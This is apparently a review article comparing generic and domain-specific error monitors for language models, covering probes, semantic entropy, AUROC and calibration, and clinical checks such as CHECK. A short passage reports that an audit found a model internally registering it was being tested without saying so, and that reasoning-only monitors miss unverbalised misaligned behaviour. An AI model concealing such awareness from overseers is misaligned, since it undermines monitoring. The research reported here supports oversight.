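# Generic and Domain-Specific Error Monitors for Deployed Language Models

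## What an error monitor does and how it is scored

An error monitor scores the risk that a language model's answer is wrong and flags the answer when the score passes a threshold. Language models need this check because they write false answers as fluently as true ones, so a reader who doesn't know the subject has little basis for telling them apart. These errors have reached the courts. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) identified more than 1,000 legal filings with fabricated citations.

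Generic monitors are for any subject, and their builders train them on broad text or not at all. Domain-specific monitors are for one field, such as medicine, law or code, and their builders train them on labelled errors from that field or connect them to its own sources of truth. Researchers disagree about whether one generic monitor can serve every field.

### Where the monitor sits

A monitor can act before the model starts to answer. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) recorded a model's internal activity at the end of the question and used it to predict whether the answer would be right. A system can use such a prediction to send the question elsewhere. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used this approach to choose a model from a pool for each mathematics problem. They matched the accuracy of the best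 single model at up to 70% lower cost.

Other monitors run while the model is writing. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, score every token (a word or piece of a word) as it appears. When any token's score exceeds a set threshold, their system stops the answer and substitutes a reply such as "I don't know". They tested this on short factual questions with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. Without the monitor, the model attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stricter thresholds raised the accuracy of the remaining answers, but reducing false answers meaningfully also removed about half of the correct ones, which Obeso and colleagues call impractical.

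A monitor can also check the answer after it is finished. Microsoft's *Groundedness detection*, an Azure service, compares the answer with documents the customer supplies. In one of Microsoft's examples, a chatbot gives an interest rate of 5% where the document has 4.5%. The service flags the figure and, if the customer has turned on correction, returns the sentence with the rate changed to 4.5%.

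Operators choose separately what to do with a flagged answer. AWS's *GuardrailContextualGroundingFilter* setting can either block the answer and show a stock message, or let it through and only report the detection. Medical systems tend to involve a person. CHECK, which Garcia-Fernandez, Felipe and colleagues (2025) describe in *Trustworthy AI for Medicine*, runs a clinical database check alongside a statistical classifier. It confirms an answer that passes both and highlights one that fails both, which another model can then help to rewrite. When the two checks disagree, it alerts the user and sends the answer to a human expert. *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025) puts a larger model between the small one and the expert, so the expert reviews only the cases that neither model could settle.

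In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) have the system answer question x when its risk score r(x) is at most a threshold τ, and abstain otherwise. To choose τ, they take a calibration set of answers already marked right or wrong and pick the largest τ at which the share of wrong answers among those let through is no higher than a target α. An operator who will tolerate one wrong answer in twenty sets α to 0.05. The observed error rate on a small calibration set can be low by chance, so *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) instead requires an upper confidence bound on the error rate to meet the target.

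### What counts as an error

Much of the research literature calls the task "hallucination" detection, which is a poor name for what a monitor should detect. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, cite a survey that found 31 frameworks for defining hallucination, and they count every kind of error as hallucination, including bias and failures of common sense. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, prefer "error detection" because "hallucination" means different things in different domains.

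The difference matters in practice because many serious mistakes involve no invention. A brief can cite a real case for a point that the case does not support, or give the wrong page; Liu and colleagues list both among their five types of citation failure. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) concerns misattributed numbers in papers that AI research agents write. Software agents can also make mistakes when they call a tool, which means sending an instruction to another program. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) sorts these mistakes into six categories, including wrong values, missing parameters and unnecessary calls. Only one of the six, an invented tool or parameter, is a hallucination in the everyday sense. A program can also run without an error message and still not do what the user wanted.

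Even on a single task, a monitor can score well under one reasonable definition of error and badly under another. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) planted mistakes in chains of reasoning and trained a classifier on the model's internal activity. The classifier detected the planted mistakes almost perfectly, but it did no better than chance at predicting which of the damaged chains would end in failure. It might be useful to a developer who wants to clean up the reasoning, but it would not help one who wants to stop bad final answers.

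### How to score a monitor

An error monitor's performance is usually summarized by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which some papers shorten to AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. For example, suppose a monitor gives two wrong answers risk scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one, and the wrong answer has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

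| | Right answer at 0.6 | Right answer at 0.3 | Right answer at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer at 0.9 | correct order | correct order | correct order |
| Wrong answer at 0.4 | reversed | correct order | correct order |

Five of the six pairs are in the correct order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect monitor scores 1.0.

Because the AUROC needs no threshold, it is convenient for research but incomplete for deployment. An operator also wants recall, the share of all wrong answers that the monitor flags, and precision, the share of flagged answers that are wrong. With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor above flags the answers at 0.9 and 0.6. It catches one of the two errors, and one of its two flags is a false alarm, so recall and precision are both 50%. With a threshold of 0.35, it flags three answers and catches both errors, so recall rises to 100% and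 precision to 67%, while the AUROC stays at 0.83.

A monitor can score well on one measure and still miss many errors or raise many false alarms. The strongest monitor that Obeso and colleagues built has an AUROC of 0.90 on long factual answers from Llama-3.3-70B. When it falsely flags 10% of the sound names, dates and citations, its recall is 72%, so it misses more than a quarter of the fabricated ones. In the legal tests by Liu and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5 with search tools reached 84.4% recall but an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, of only 55.0%. That implies a precision of about 41%, so most of its flags were false alarms.

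The base rate is the share of all answers in a domain that are wrong, here two in five. It varies widely even within one field. In *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (Gros and Devanbu, 2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote programs for several standard problem sets, failing 15% of the problems in one and 76% in another that came from real software projects. Precision depends on the base rate as well as on the monitor.

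Calibration is how closely a monitor's stated probabilities of error match the observed error rates. When a calibrated monitor gives answers a 30% risk of error, about 30% of them are wrong. A monitor can rank answers well and still be badly calibrated. Dividing the five scores above by ten leaves the AUROC at 0.83, but the average stated risk drops below 5% when 40% of the answers are wrong, and a threshold of 0.5 now flags nothing. A monitor that gives every answer a risk of 0.4 is perfectly calibrated on this set, but its AUROC is 0.5 and it is useless for telling wrong answers from right ones.

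Gros and Devanbu warn about that second case. A common measure, the expected calibration error (ECE), sorts predictions into bands and averages the gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency in each band. It is near zero for a monitor that merely repeats the base rate, so they also use the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a wrong answer as 1 and a right one as 0. Lower is better. The five original scores have a Brier score of 0.166, against 0.24 for the monitor that always gives 0.4. Ranking and calibration also conflict in real data. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) compared ways of predicting when a model is sensitive to shortcuts in physics problems. The combination of signals with the highest AUROC also had the highest ECE, 0.171 against 0.091 for a simpler measure of the model's uncertainty.

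If a test mixes easy and hard questions, a monitor can get a high AUROC by recognising the hard ones, even if it can't tell a good answer from a bad one. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) separates these two abilities by also comparing different answers to the same question. Early in a model's reasoning, its internal activity added little to comparisons across questions once difficulty was taken into account, but it could still separate two answers to the same question.

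These figures hold only for the kind of answers they were measured on. Transfer means using a monitor on a domain or dataset other than the one it was trained on. Careful studies report performance under transfer separately from performance on the original domain or dataset.

### What the monitor learned from and what it consults

People comparing generic and domain-specific monitors often treat two questions as one. The first is whether the builders trained the monitor on broad text or on labelled errors from one field. The second is what evidence the monitor uses to judge an answer. It can use a self-signal, which is evidence from the model itself, or an external check, which compares the answer with something outside the model, such as a case-law database, a patient record or a test suite.

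An operator can get a self-signal by asking the model how confident it is, or by asking it the same question several times and measuring how much the answers vary. With access to the model's workings, the operator can also read its hidden states. A language model computes in layers, and a hidden state is the long list of numbers it produces at each layer and word position. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that takes a hidden state and predicts whether the answer is right. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues averaged the hidden states that preceded right answers, averaged those that preceded wrong ones, and scored each new question by the position of its hidden state along the line between the two averages. Obeso and colleagues instead fit p = σ(w·h + b), where h is the hidden state, w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps the result to the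 range from 0 to 1.

These signals can disagree. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) shows two mathematics solutions by one small model, which rated its confidence at 5 out of 5 both times. A probe gave the correct solution a risk of 0.004 and the wrong one 0.932. Two selected examples are little evidence of how often this happens. The average benefit of hidden states may be modest. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) first combined all the other signals they could use, including the text, the token probabilities and the agreement between repeated answers. Adding hidden states then raised the AUROC by about 0.004 on one cybersecurity task and 0.039 on another.

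Training and evidence combine in four ways:

- **Broad training, self-signal.** The probes of Obeso and colleagues learned from answers about many topics, including biographies, scientific subjects and court cases, and they read the model's hidden states.
- **One field, self-signal.** Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, used medical question sets to build a probe on the model's own activity, with AUROCs between 0.77 and 0.86.
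- **Broad training, external check.** Microsoft's service on its "Generic" setting compares business or customer-support text with the customer's documents.
- **One field, external check.** *ThinknCheck* (2026) presents a general program for checking claims against documents, and a separate version specialised for science and mathematics.

Some systems do not fit neatly into these categories. Liu and colleagues tested models with general training that searched legal databases, so only the monitor's evidence was domain-specific. Such a monitor needs no labelled legal errors to learn from, but it does need access to the databases, and Liu and colleagues found that restricted access held back even the best system. OpenAI does not release GPT-4o's hidden states, so Gros and Devanbu passed the code it wrote through a small open model and probed that model's hidden states instead. This is neither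 strictly a self-signal nor a check against a source of truth.

### Three positions

Some people argue that a single generic monitor is enough. Some evidence for this view comes from Obeso and colleagues, whose simpler probe, trained mainly to spot fabricated names, dates and citations, reached AUROCs of 0.87 on unseen medical questions and 0.86 on mathematics.

Others hold that each high-stakes field needs its own monitor. Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues argue that a model can learn a false medical claim in training and repeat it with the same statistical signs as a true one, so only a check against a database or by an expert will catch it.

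A middle position is that different fields share an error signal, but that it must be fitted to data from each field. Gros and Devanbu report that a probe trained only on code showed some signs of detecting errors in ordinary prose, but only after they refitted its probability scale.

Supporters of generic and domain-specific monitors disagree about how well monitors transfer between domains, and the results conflict. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) describes a detector that fell to the level of guessing on one dataset when it kept the settings chosen for another. The two camps also disagree about missed errors, especially those that a model repeats every time somebody asks, and about thresholds, because a cut-off chosen on trivia questions may let through a very different share of wrong answers in a clinic. Finally, they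 disagree about how much local validation a hospital or law firm needs before it relies on a monitor from elsewhere. If it needs a large set of errors labelled by experts, the generic monitor loses much of its cost advantage.

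## The case for one generic monitor

A company that runs a general-purpose chatbot doesn't choose what its users ask. In one hour the chatbot may answer questions about drug doses, tenancy law, income tax and Python, and a single question can belong to two fields. To cover all of this with domain-specific monitors, the company would need experts to label errors in every field and a reliable way to decide which monitor should judge which answer. No organisation can do this for every subject its users raise. Supporters of a generic monitor start from this problem. They also make the empirical claims that a model often contains information about whether it is likely to fail, and that reading this information takes little compute.

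Researchers have tested both claims mostly on factual questions, where the support is good. Their methods for extracting the information range from the simplest, which needs only a prompt, to the most demanding, which reads the model's hidden states at every word.

### Asking the model whether its answer is true

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) studied Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. They had a model answer a question, then showed it the question and its answer and asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, so they could read the probability of "(A)" directly. They call this probability P(True), and an operator can use 1 − P(True) as a risk score.

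Without further help, the models' P(True) was close to 50% for typical answers and badly calibrated. Performance improved when Kadavath and colleagues showed the model five of its own answers before asking it to judge one of them. For "Who was the third president of the United States?", for example, the model saw James Monroe, John Adams, George Washington and Thomas Jefferson (twice), and then had to judge Monroe. Seeing the extra answers helped a lot with short answers but less with computer programs and worked mathematics solutions.

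Calibration improved when the prompt also included 20 worked examples of the same task, although the extra examples did little to help rank right answers above wrong ones. This improvement is not entirely generic, because the examples came from the same test set as the questions. To get the same benefit, a hospital would need a handful of medical answers that someone had already judged.

The results from larger models give more support to generic monitors. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right far more often than the average answer, and the gap widened with model size, so self-evaluation was improving faster than the answers themselves. If that pattern holds, upgrading the model also improves a generic monitor, without new labels.

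Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before answering, the probability that they would get a question right, which they call P(IK), for "I know". For each trivia question, they drew 30 answers from the model and used the share that were correct as the training target. The trained predictor had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions. On tasks it wasn't trained on, its AUROC ranged from 0.93 on arithmetic down to 0.61 on story completion. Its estimate also rose when the prompt included a document relevant to the question, so the estimate depended on more than how obscure the topic was.

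Asking a model to state its confidence as a number is easier still, since it works through any chat window, but the results are worse. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues asked six open models how likely they were, from 0 to 100%, to answer each question correctly. On trivia, the AUROCs ranged from 0.50 to 0.64. The stated confidence of Llama-3.1-8B was no better than chance on trivia, cities, birth years and Olympic medals. The one exception was simple sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?", where the stated confidence of the much larger Llama-3.3-70B reached an AUROC of 0.91, better than any other method they tried on that model.

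### Semantic entropy

Repeated answers to the same question are hard to compare because a model can phrase one answer in many ways. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) therefore groups the answers by meaning first. Two answers go into the same group if each entails the other, meaning that neither could be true while the other was false. A language model, or a smaller program built for the purpose, judges the entailment.

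Semantic entropy is the spread of the answers across these groups:

SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

The sum runs over the groups, and p(c) is the probability that an answer falls in group c. In the simplest version, p(c) is the fraction of sampled answers in that group, so the operator needs only the text of the answers.

Suppose we ask a model "What is the capital of France?" ten times, and it answers "Paris" five times, "It's Paris" three times and "France's capital Paris" twice. If each wording counts as a different answer, the entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or 1.03. But all ten answers mean the same thing, so they form one group with p = 1, and the semantic entropy is 0.

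Now suppose a user asks for the target of Sotorasib, a cancer drug. Seven answers correctly give KRAS G12C and three incorrectly give KRAS G12D, with no variation in wording within each group. Both measures equal −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3), or 0.61. A monitor that counted wordings would treat the Paris question as riskier, while one that used semantic entropy would correctly flag the drug question first.

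The score applies to the question as a whole, so all ten answers about Sotorasib get a risk of 0.61, including the seven that are right. This suits a system that declines risky questions, but it won't help a user decide which of two conflicting answers to believe.

Farquhar and colleagues tested six models on five question sets, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and mathematical word problems. With ten answers per question, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79. P(True) averaged 0.70, and entropy without the grouping step averaged 0.69. A classifier trained on the model's final hidden state also averaged 0.69, and it did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset.

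A trained monitor works only if future errors resemble the ones it learned from. Farquhar and colleagues point out that this is often not the case in new situations, or when the people labelling the errors can't recognise them. Semantic entropy uses no labelled errors, so an operator can use it in a new field from the first day.

The method can flag correct answers. In one test, a model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB had launched its digital service sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998", and the grouping step treated these as different meanings. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the method also misses any error the model repeats every time.

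Long answers take much more work to check. For biographies written by OpenAI's GPT-4, researchers split each one into separate claims and had a model write questions that each claim might answer. They then sampled three new answers to each question and measured the semantic entropy of those answers and the original claim together. Even for a short answer, generating ten samples takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, and comparing their meanings adds more.

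### The difference-of-means probe

A probe avoids the repeated answers, because it reads numbers that the model has already computed. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used one of the simplest kinds, the one described earlier that places each question on a line between two averages. Let h be the hidden state at the last token of a question, μ_true the average of h over the questions that the model got right, and μ_false the average over those it got wrong. The difference between the averages, w, gives the direction of the line:

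w = μ_true − μ_false

score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

Here μ is the midpoint between the two averages and ‖w‖ is the length of w. A positive score means the question lies on the "right answer" side of the midpoint.

Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. If μ_true is (4, 3) and μ_false is (1, −1), then w is (3, 4), its length is 5, and the midpoint is (2.5, 1). Subtracting the midpoint from a hidden state of (5, 2) gives (2.5, 1). The score is then (2.5 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 5 = 2.3, so the probe predicts success. A question with hidden state (1, 0) scores −1.7, so the probe predicts failure. To get a risk score, the operator reverses the sign.

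They built such a probe for each of six open models, ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters, using questions from TriviaQA, a large public collection of trivia. They then tested the probes, without any retraining, on five other sets of questions:

- the country in which a city lies
- the birth year of a notable person
- the country that won a given Olympic gold medal
- simple sums
- GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that take several steps

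The two rival methods were the model's stated confidence and a classifier that used only the text of the question, converted into numbers by a separate OpenAI model. The classifier learned which questions each model tended to get wrong, so a probe that merely detected hard questions from their wording would have no advantage over it.

The table shows the lowest and highest AUROC across the six models, and the difference between the probe and the better rival on the same model.

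| Test questions | AUROC of the trivia-trained probe | Difference from the better rival |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (new questions) | 0.73 to 0.83 | −0.06 to +0.07 |
| Birth years | 0.68 to 0.83 | +0.06 to +0.12 |
| Cities | 0.73 to 0.88 | +0.07 to +0.22 |
| Olympic medals | 0.59 to 0.77 | −0.04 to +0.11 |
| Simple sums | 0.78 to 0.86 | −0.08 to +0.35 |
| GSM8K | 0.50 to 0.60 | −0.10 to +0.02 |

These differences come from subtracting the published AUROCs. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues give larger gains in their text for some sets, such as 10 to 22 points on birth years, but their results do not support those figures.

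The text classifier beat the probe on new trivia questions for five of the six models, but the probe did better on cities and birth years for all six. The classifier had apparently learned patterns in how trivia questions are worded, which were of little use on other subjects. The probe had found a signal in the model that carried over to those subjects, and a generic monitor needs such a signal.

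It also needed little data. About 160 trivia questions were enough for robust performance, and 2,560 worked as well as all 48,540. Calculating the direction took less than three minutes on an ordinary processor. Running the models to collect their hidden states and answers took most of the computation.

Some models replied "I don't know" to certain questions, although the prompt had told them to give an answer in a fixed format. Those questions had the lowest scores on average, lower even than questions the model answered incorrectly. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues therefore suggest that the direction also measures confidence.

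Wrong answers can still score highly, however. Mistral 7B gave 1892 as the birth year of the writer A. A. Milne, ten years too late, and this was among its highest-scoring wrong answers. This may be because the probe partly detects whether a name is familiar. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier research in which the mechanism for recognizing a known entity appeared to be separate from the mechanisms that retrieve facts about it. A famous name could then produce a high score even when the model retrieves the wrong date.

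The probe performed close to chance on GSM8K, and training it on more trivia questions did not help. The rival methods did no better. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that a model may represent success at recalling facts differently from success at reasoning. Some information about whether the model would succeed was present before it began its answer, since probes trained on GSM8K itself sorted the benchmark's questions with about 66% accuracy, against 50% for the trivia-trained probes.

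Probes trained on each of the smaller sets, apart from those for cities and birth years, mostly pointed in unrelated directions. This suggests that some had learned cues specific to one set of questions. The trivia probes transferred best overall, probably because trivia covers so many subjects.

The unfamiliar domains in this study are similar to trivia. Cities, birth years and medals are all short facts from public tables, each with one right answer that a computer can grade, which is partly why Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues chose them. A doctor may need to know whether a drug is safe for a patient with failing kidneys, and a lawyer whether an old precedent still holds after a later ruling. Such questions require several facts and some judgement about how they fit together. The study is good evidence for a generic monitor of factual recall, but it did not include medicine or law.

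### Token-level probes for long answers

A trivia answer contains one claim, whereas a page of medical advice may contain dozens, most of them right. With one score for the whole page, a reader would not know which sentence to check. Obeso and colleagues built probes that use the formula set out earlier to score each token. Getting labels for individual words was the difficult part.

Obeso and colleagues began with LongFact, a set of 2,280 requests for detailed factual answers, and added about ten times as many new ones, some of which asked for citations. After a model answered, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for each name, date, citation or similar item in the text. It labelled each item as supported, not supported or lacking enough information, and they counted the last two as fabricated. Every token in an item received the same label. They trained the main probes on about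 25,000 answers from five models.

This method labels every token in "born in 2002" as "fabricated", even if only the final digits are wrong. Obeso and colleagues therefore changed the training objective during training. At first, the objective penalised the probe for each token it misjudged. Later, only the highest-scoring token in each item counted, so the probe could learn to react to the digits and ignore "born in". In testing, an item's risk is also the highest score of any of its tokens.

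The monitor has two versions. One is a linear probe that leaves the model unchanged. The other also trains LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights inserted into the model, which improve detection but can alter what the model writes. For Llama-3.1-8B, a penalty on such changes kept the model's output almost the same, and the AUROC on long factual answers was still 0.89. The table gives AUROCs for the larger Llama-3.3-70B.

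| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers (HealthBench) | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Trivia | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics problems (MATH) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The medical and mathematical results are the best evidence here for a generic monitor. None of the probe's training questions came from HealthBench or MATH, and the mathematics problems contain few names or dates that a model could fabricate. The probe did as well on medical answers as on the kind of text it was trained on, while semantic entropy did much worse on the medical answers.

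The mathematics result also contrasts with the failure on GSM8K. Both studies used Llama-3.3-70B, but the probe that read only the question had an AUROC of 0.50, while the one that read the written solution reached 0.86. The problem sets and the training differed too, so when the probe was applied may explain only part of the gap. Still, a finished solution gives a monitor more information than the question alone.

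HealthBench was only partly new to the probe. The training requests included biomedical topics such as "molecular mechanisms of viral DNA replication", so the probe had seen medical language, though not these questions. The test also checked only whether particular items in the answer were fabricated, and a reply can name real drugs and real conditions but still recommend the wrong treatment. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that many factual errors misstate how real things are related, and that their method does not directly target these errors.

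The labels contain errors. A person who checked 50 items agreed with Claude's label on 84%. In a separate check, Obeso and colleagues planted 904 errors in passages paraphrased from Wikipedia. The labelling system caught 81% of these errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unaltered items. The same system labelled the long answers in the tests, so an AUROC of 0.90 there measures agreement with imperfect labels, and the monitor's true performance could be higher or lower.

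Probes transferred better from long answers to short ones than the reverse. Those trained only on long answers came within 0.05 AUROC of trivia-trained probes on trivia. Those trained only on trivia fell about 0.10 short of long-answer probes on long answers, and adding more trivia did not close the gap. A generic monitor meant to cover long reports therefore needs long reports in its training data, even though trivia questions are the cheapest to label.

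Transfer between models was better. Obeso and colleagues trained a probe on each of five models and used each probe to check answers by the other four, passing the text through the probe's own model. The AUROC usually fell by only 0.02 to 0.04. Probes on larger models did better, and answers from smaller models were easier to check. A probe on Mistral-Small-24B also did about as well when trained on Llama-3.1-8B's answers as when trained on Mistral's own.

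If one model's hidden states expose another model's errors nearly as well as its own, a company that runs several models can label errors once and reuse the labels. It would also mean that much of the signal must concern the text, such as whether a name and a date plausibly belong together, rather than a model's private knowledge of its own failures. But Kadavath and colleagues found some evidence of private knowledge. Given two models of similar ability, each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's. A generic monitor can use both kinds of information, so the case for it doesn't depend on how much comes from each.

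Obeso and colleagues do not consider their probes reliable enough for production. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 items in long answers are fabricated. At the setting described earlier, their best probe catches 72% of fabricated items and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. It would therefore catch 72 fabricated items and raise 90 false alarms, so more than half of its flags would be wrong.

### Cost and unfamiliar datasets

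Han, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, tested probes on open models with up to 405 billion parameters. The probes needed only one answer and performed about as well as methods that sample many, with up to 100 times less computation. The researchers also used the hidden states of smaller open models to check text from other models, which is useful to companies that use a model through an API and can't see its hidden states.

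*DRIFT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026) further reduced the computation needed for detection. Its detector is a small neural network that reads hidden states from one of the model's middle layers and uses less than 0.1% of the computation the model needs to write one token. One version reads only the question, so it can run while the model starts its answer and pass a risky question to a stronger model almost at once. The other version also reads the answer, and it was more accurate in every test. On one set of questions, the detector's AUROC rose steadily as it was given more of each answer, by 4.9 points in all.

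The detector beat the rival methods in 10 of the 12 combinations of three models and four sets of questions. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the version that reads the answer had AUROCs from 0.87 to 0.94, against 0.74 to 0.81 for semantic entropy. The advertised gain of 13 points comes from comparing two detectors that see only the question. But when both could use the answer, the lead over the same rival on the same dataset was under 3 points.

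Bhatnagar and colleagues chose middle layers because they expected the last layers, which are more specialized for choosing the next word, to lose information about confidence. On Qwen-2.5-7B, detection was best around layer 20 of 28. This may partly explain why the final-state classifier that Farquhar and colleagues tested earlier did badly. But Obeso and colleagues got strong results with probes placed 95% of the way through the model, so late layers don't always do badly.

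Bhatnagar and colleagues trained the detector on one set of questions and used it on another, which is the important test for a generic monitor. They fixed the layer in advance, since choosing the best layer for each new set would have required labelled answers from it. Most AUROCs fell between 0.72 and 0.88 for the version that reads only the question, and between 0.75 and 0.93 for the version that also reads the answer. They conclude that an operator can train one detector on whatever labelled data is available and use it on varied questions without retraining.

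That conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because all four sets consist of single questions that the model answers from memory. MMLU-Pro is closer to specialist work than trivia is, since it covers 14 professional and academic subjects, but its questions are multiple choice. Bhatnagar and colleagues did not test conversations, summaries, code or tool use, and they expect each to need its own training data. Other detectors have failed badly on new datasets.

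The paper's figures on withholding answers are hard to interpret. On TriviaQA, accuracy rises from 85.7% to 91.6% when the system rejects the 20% of questions on which it is least confident. But the paper's counts of right and wrong answers give the same model an accuracy of 56.7% on the same dataset. Until someone explains the difference, the AUROCs are the safer evidence.

### Generic monitors in production

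Anthropic has used a generic monitor based on a model's own judgement since June 2026, though it checks for misuse rather than factual errors. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) explain that the system adds a short instruction after each reply for Claude to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude reports whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should review it, with a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra computation because the system has kept the model's intermediate calculations for the conversation, so Claude only processes the instruction and writes a few more tokens.

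On Claude Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Zhang and colleagues also report that it found large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. They expect the method to improve with each new model, because the model that had the conversation also assesses it. Kadavath and colleagues saw the same tendency in 2022 when they asked models whether their answers were true.

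An error monitor that asked Claude whether its last answer was correct would have the same economics, but its accuracy might be very different. A model can recognise a request for help with a cyberattack from the conversation, but a false date in its own answer may look exactly like a true one. The 78% figure also measures agreement with another classifier, which can make mistakes.

Probes have proved useful against misuse as well. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026), a research digest, describes work in which a combination of probes and classifiers greatly reduced the cost of monitoring and made fewer errors. In such a combination, the generic monitor can screen all the traffic cheaply and pass doubtful cases to a slower check, so it doesn't have to be right every time. An operator might use an error probe the same way if it raises too many false alarms to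 be used alone.

A newer kind of tool translates hidden states into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. One describes a hidden state in words, and the other tries to rebuild the hidden state from that description. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. An operator could read about what was happening inside the model, including things that a probe's builders had not thought to look for. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model had internally registered that it was being tested but had not said so.

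However, the training rewards a description for helping the second copy rebuild the hidden state, not directly for being true, and a misleading description might help too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main examples with independent methods and found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic (2026) explains that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, and that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. A monitor that reads only the written reasoning will therefore miss more of what led to an answer, so Lindsey considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect hidden states directly. However, the monitors Lindsey describes are mainly meant to detect misaligned behaviour that a model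 does not put into words, not factual error.

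## The case for domain-specific monitors in medicine

In medicine, the harm depends on the kind of error the model makes. If a model writes the wrong admission date in a discharge summary, the mistake often does little harm, but if it lists an aspirin dose of 325 mg instead of 81 mg, the patient may take four times the intended amount. AUROC gives both errors equal weight.

*Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) includes a small survey of 70 clinicians, of whom 91.8% had come across medical hallucinations and 84.7% thought these could harm patients.

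### Errors that only the record can expose

*CuraView* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) sorts the errors in discharge summaries into seven types. Its examples show that a small change in wording can introduce an error.

| Type of error | Patient's record | Model's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | pneumonia | tuberculosis |
| Medication | aspirin 81 mg | aspirin 325 mg |
| Test result | blood glucose 96 mg/dL | blood glucose 196 mg/dL |
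| Vital sign | blood pressure 120/80 | blood pressure 180/120 |
| Negation | no history of diabetes | history of diabetes |
| Timing | admitted yesterday | admitted last week |
| Invented event | no mention | an appendectomy |

Both aspirin doses are common, so a monitor can't determine from medical knowledge alone which one this patient takes. It also can't determine the patient's allergies, and so it can't identify many contraindications, which are reasons a particular patient should not have a particular drug. Hospitals already have this patient information, which is the main reason medical researchers want monitors that can consult it.

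Omissions are even harder to detect, because a probe that scores each word has nothing to score when the model leaves out an allergy. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) studied errors in clinical summaries in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. According to Ye and colleagues, clinicians in that study labelled 12,999 sentences, found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%, and classed 44% of the hallucinations as critical. Expert reviewers can look for what is missing, but *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* describes their work as too slow and expensive for routine checks.

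Doctors make mistakes in these documents too. Ye and colleagues cite a comparison in which discharge narratives written by language models averaged 2.91 errors each, compared with 1.82 for those written by doctors.

### How CHECK works

Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues built CHECK, which pairs a database check with a statistical classifier, and first tested it on questions about clinical trials. Its database comes from ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register whose records are long and deeply nested, so they used a language model to rewrite the records of 68,152 trials with reported results as structured summaries of each trial's purpose, design, treatments, outcomes and side effects.

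Llama-3.3-70B judges an answer by deciding separately whether the database supports it and whether the database contradicts it. The two decisions together give one of four verdicts.

| | Database doesn't contradict it | Database contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| **Database supports it** | Fact | Inconsistent |
| **Database doesn't support it** | Not covered | Hallucination |

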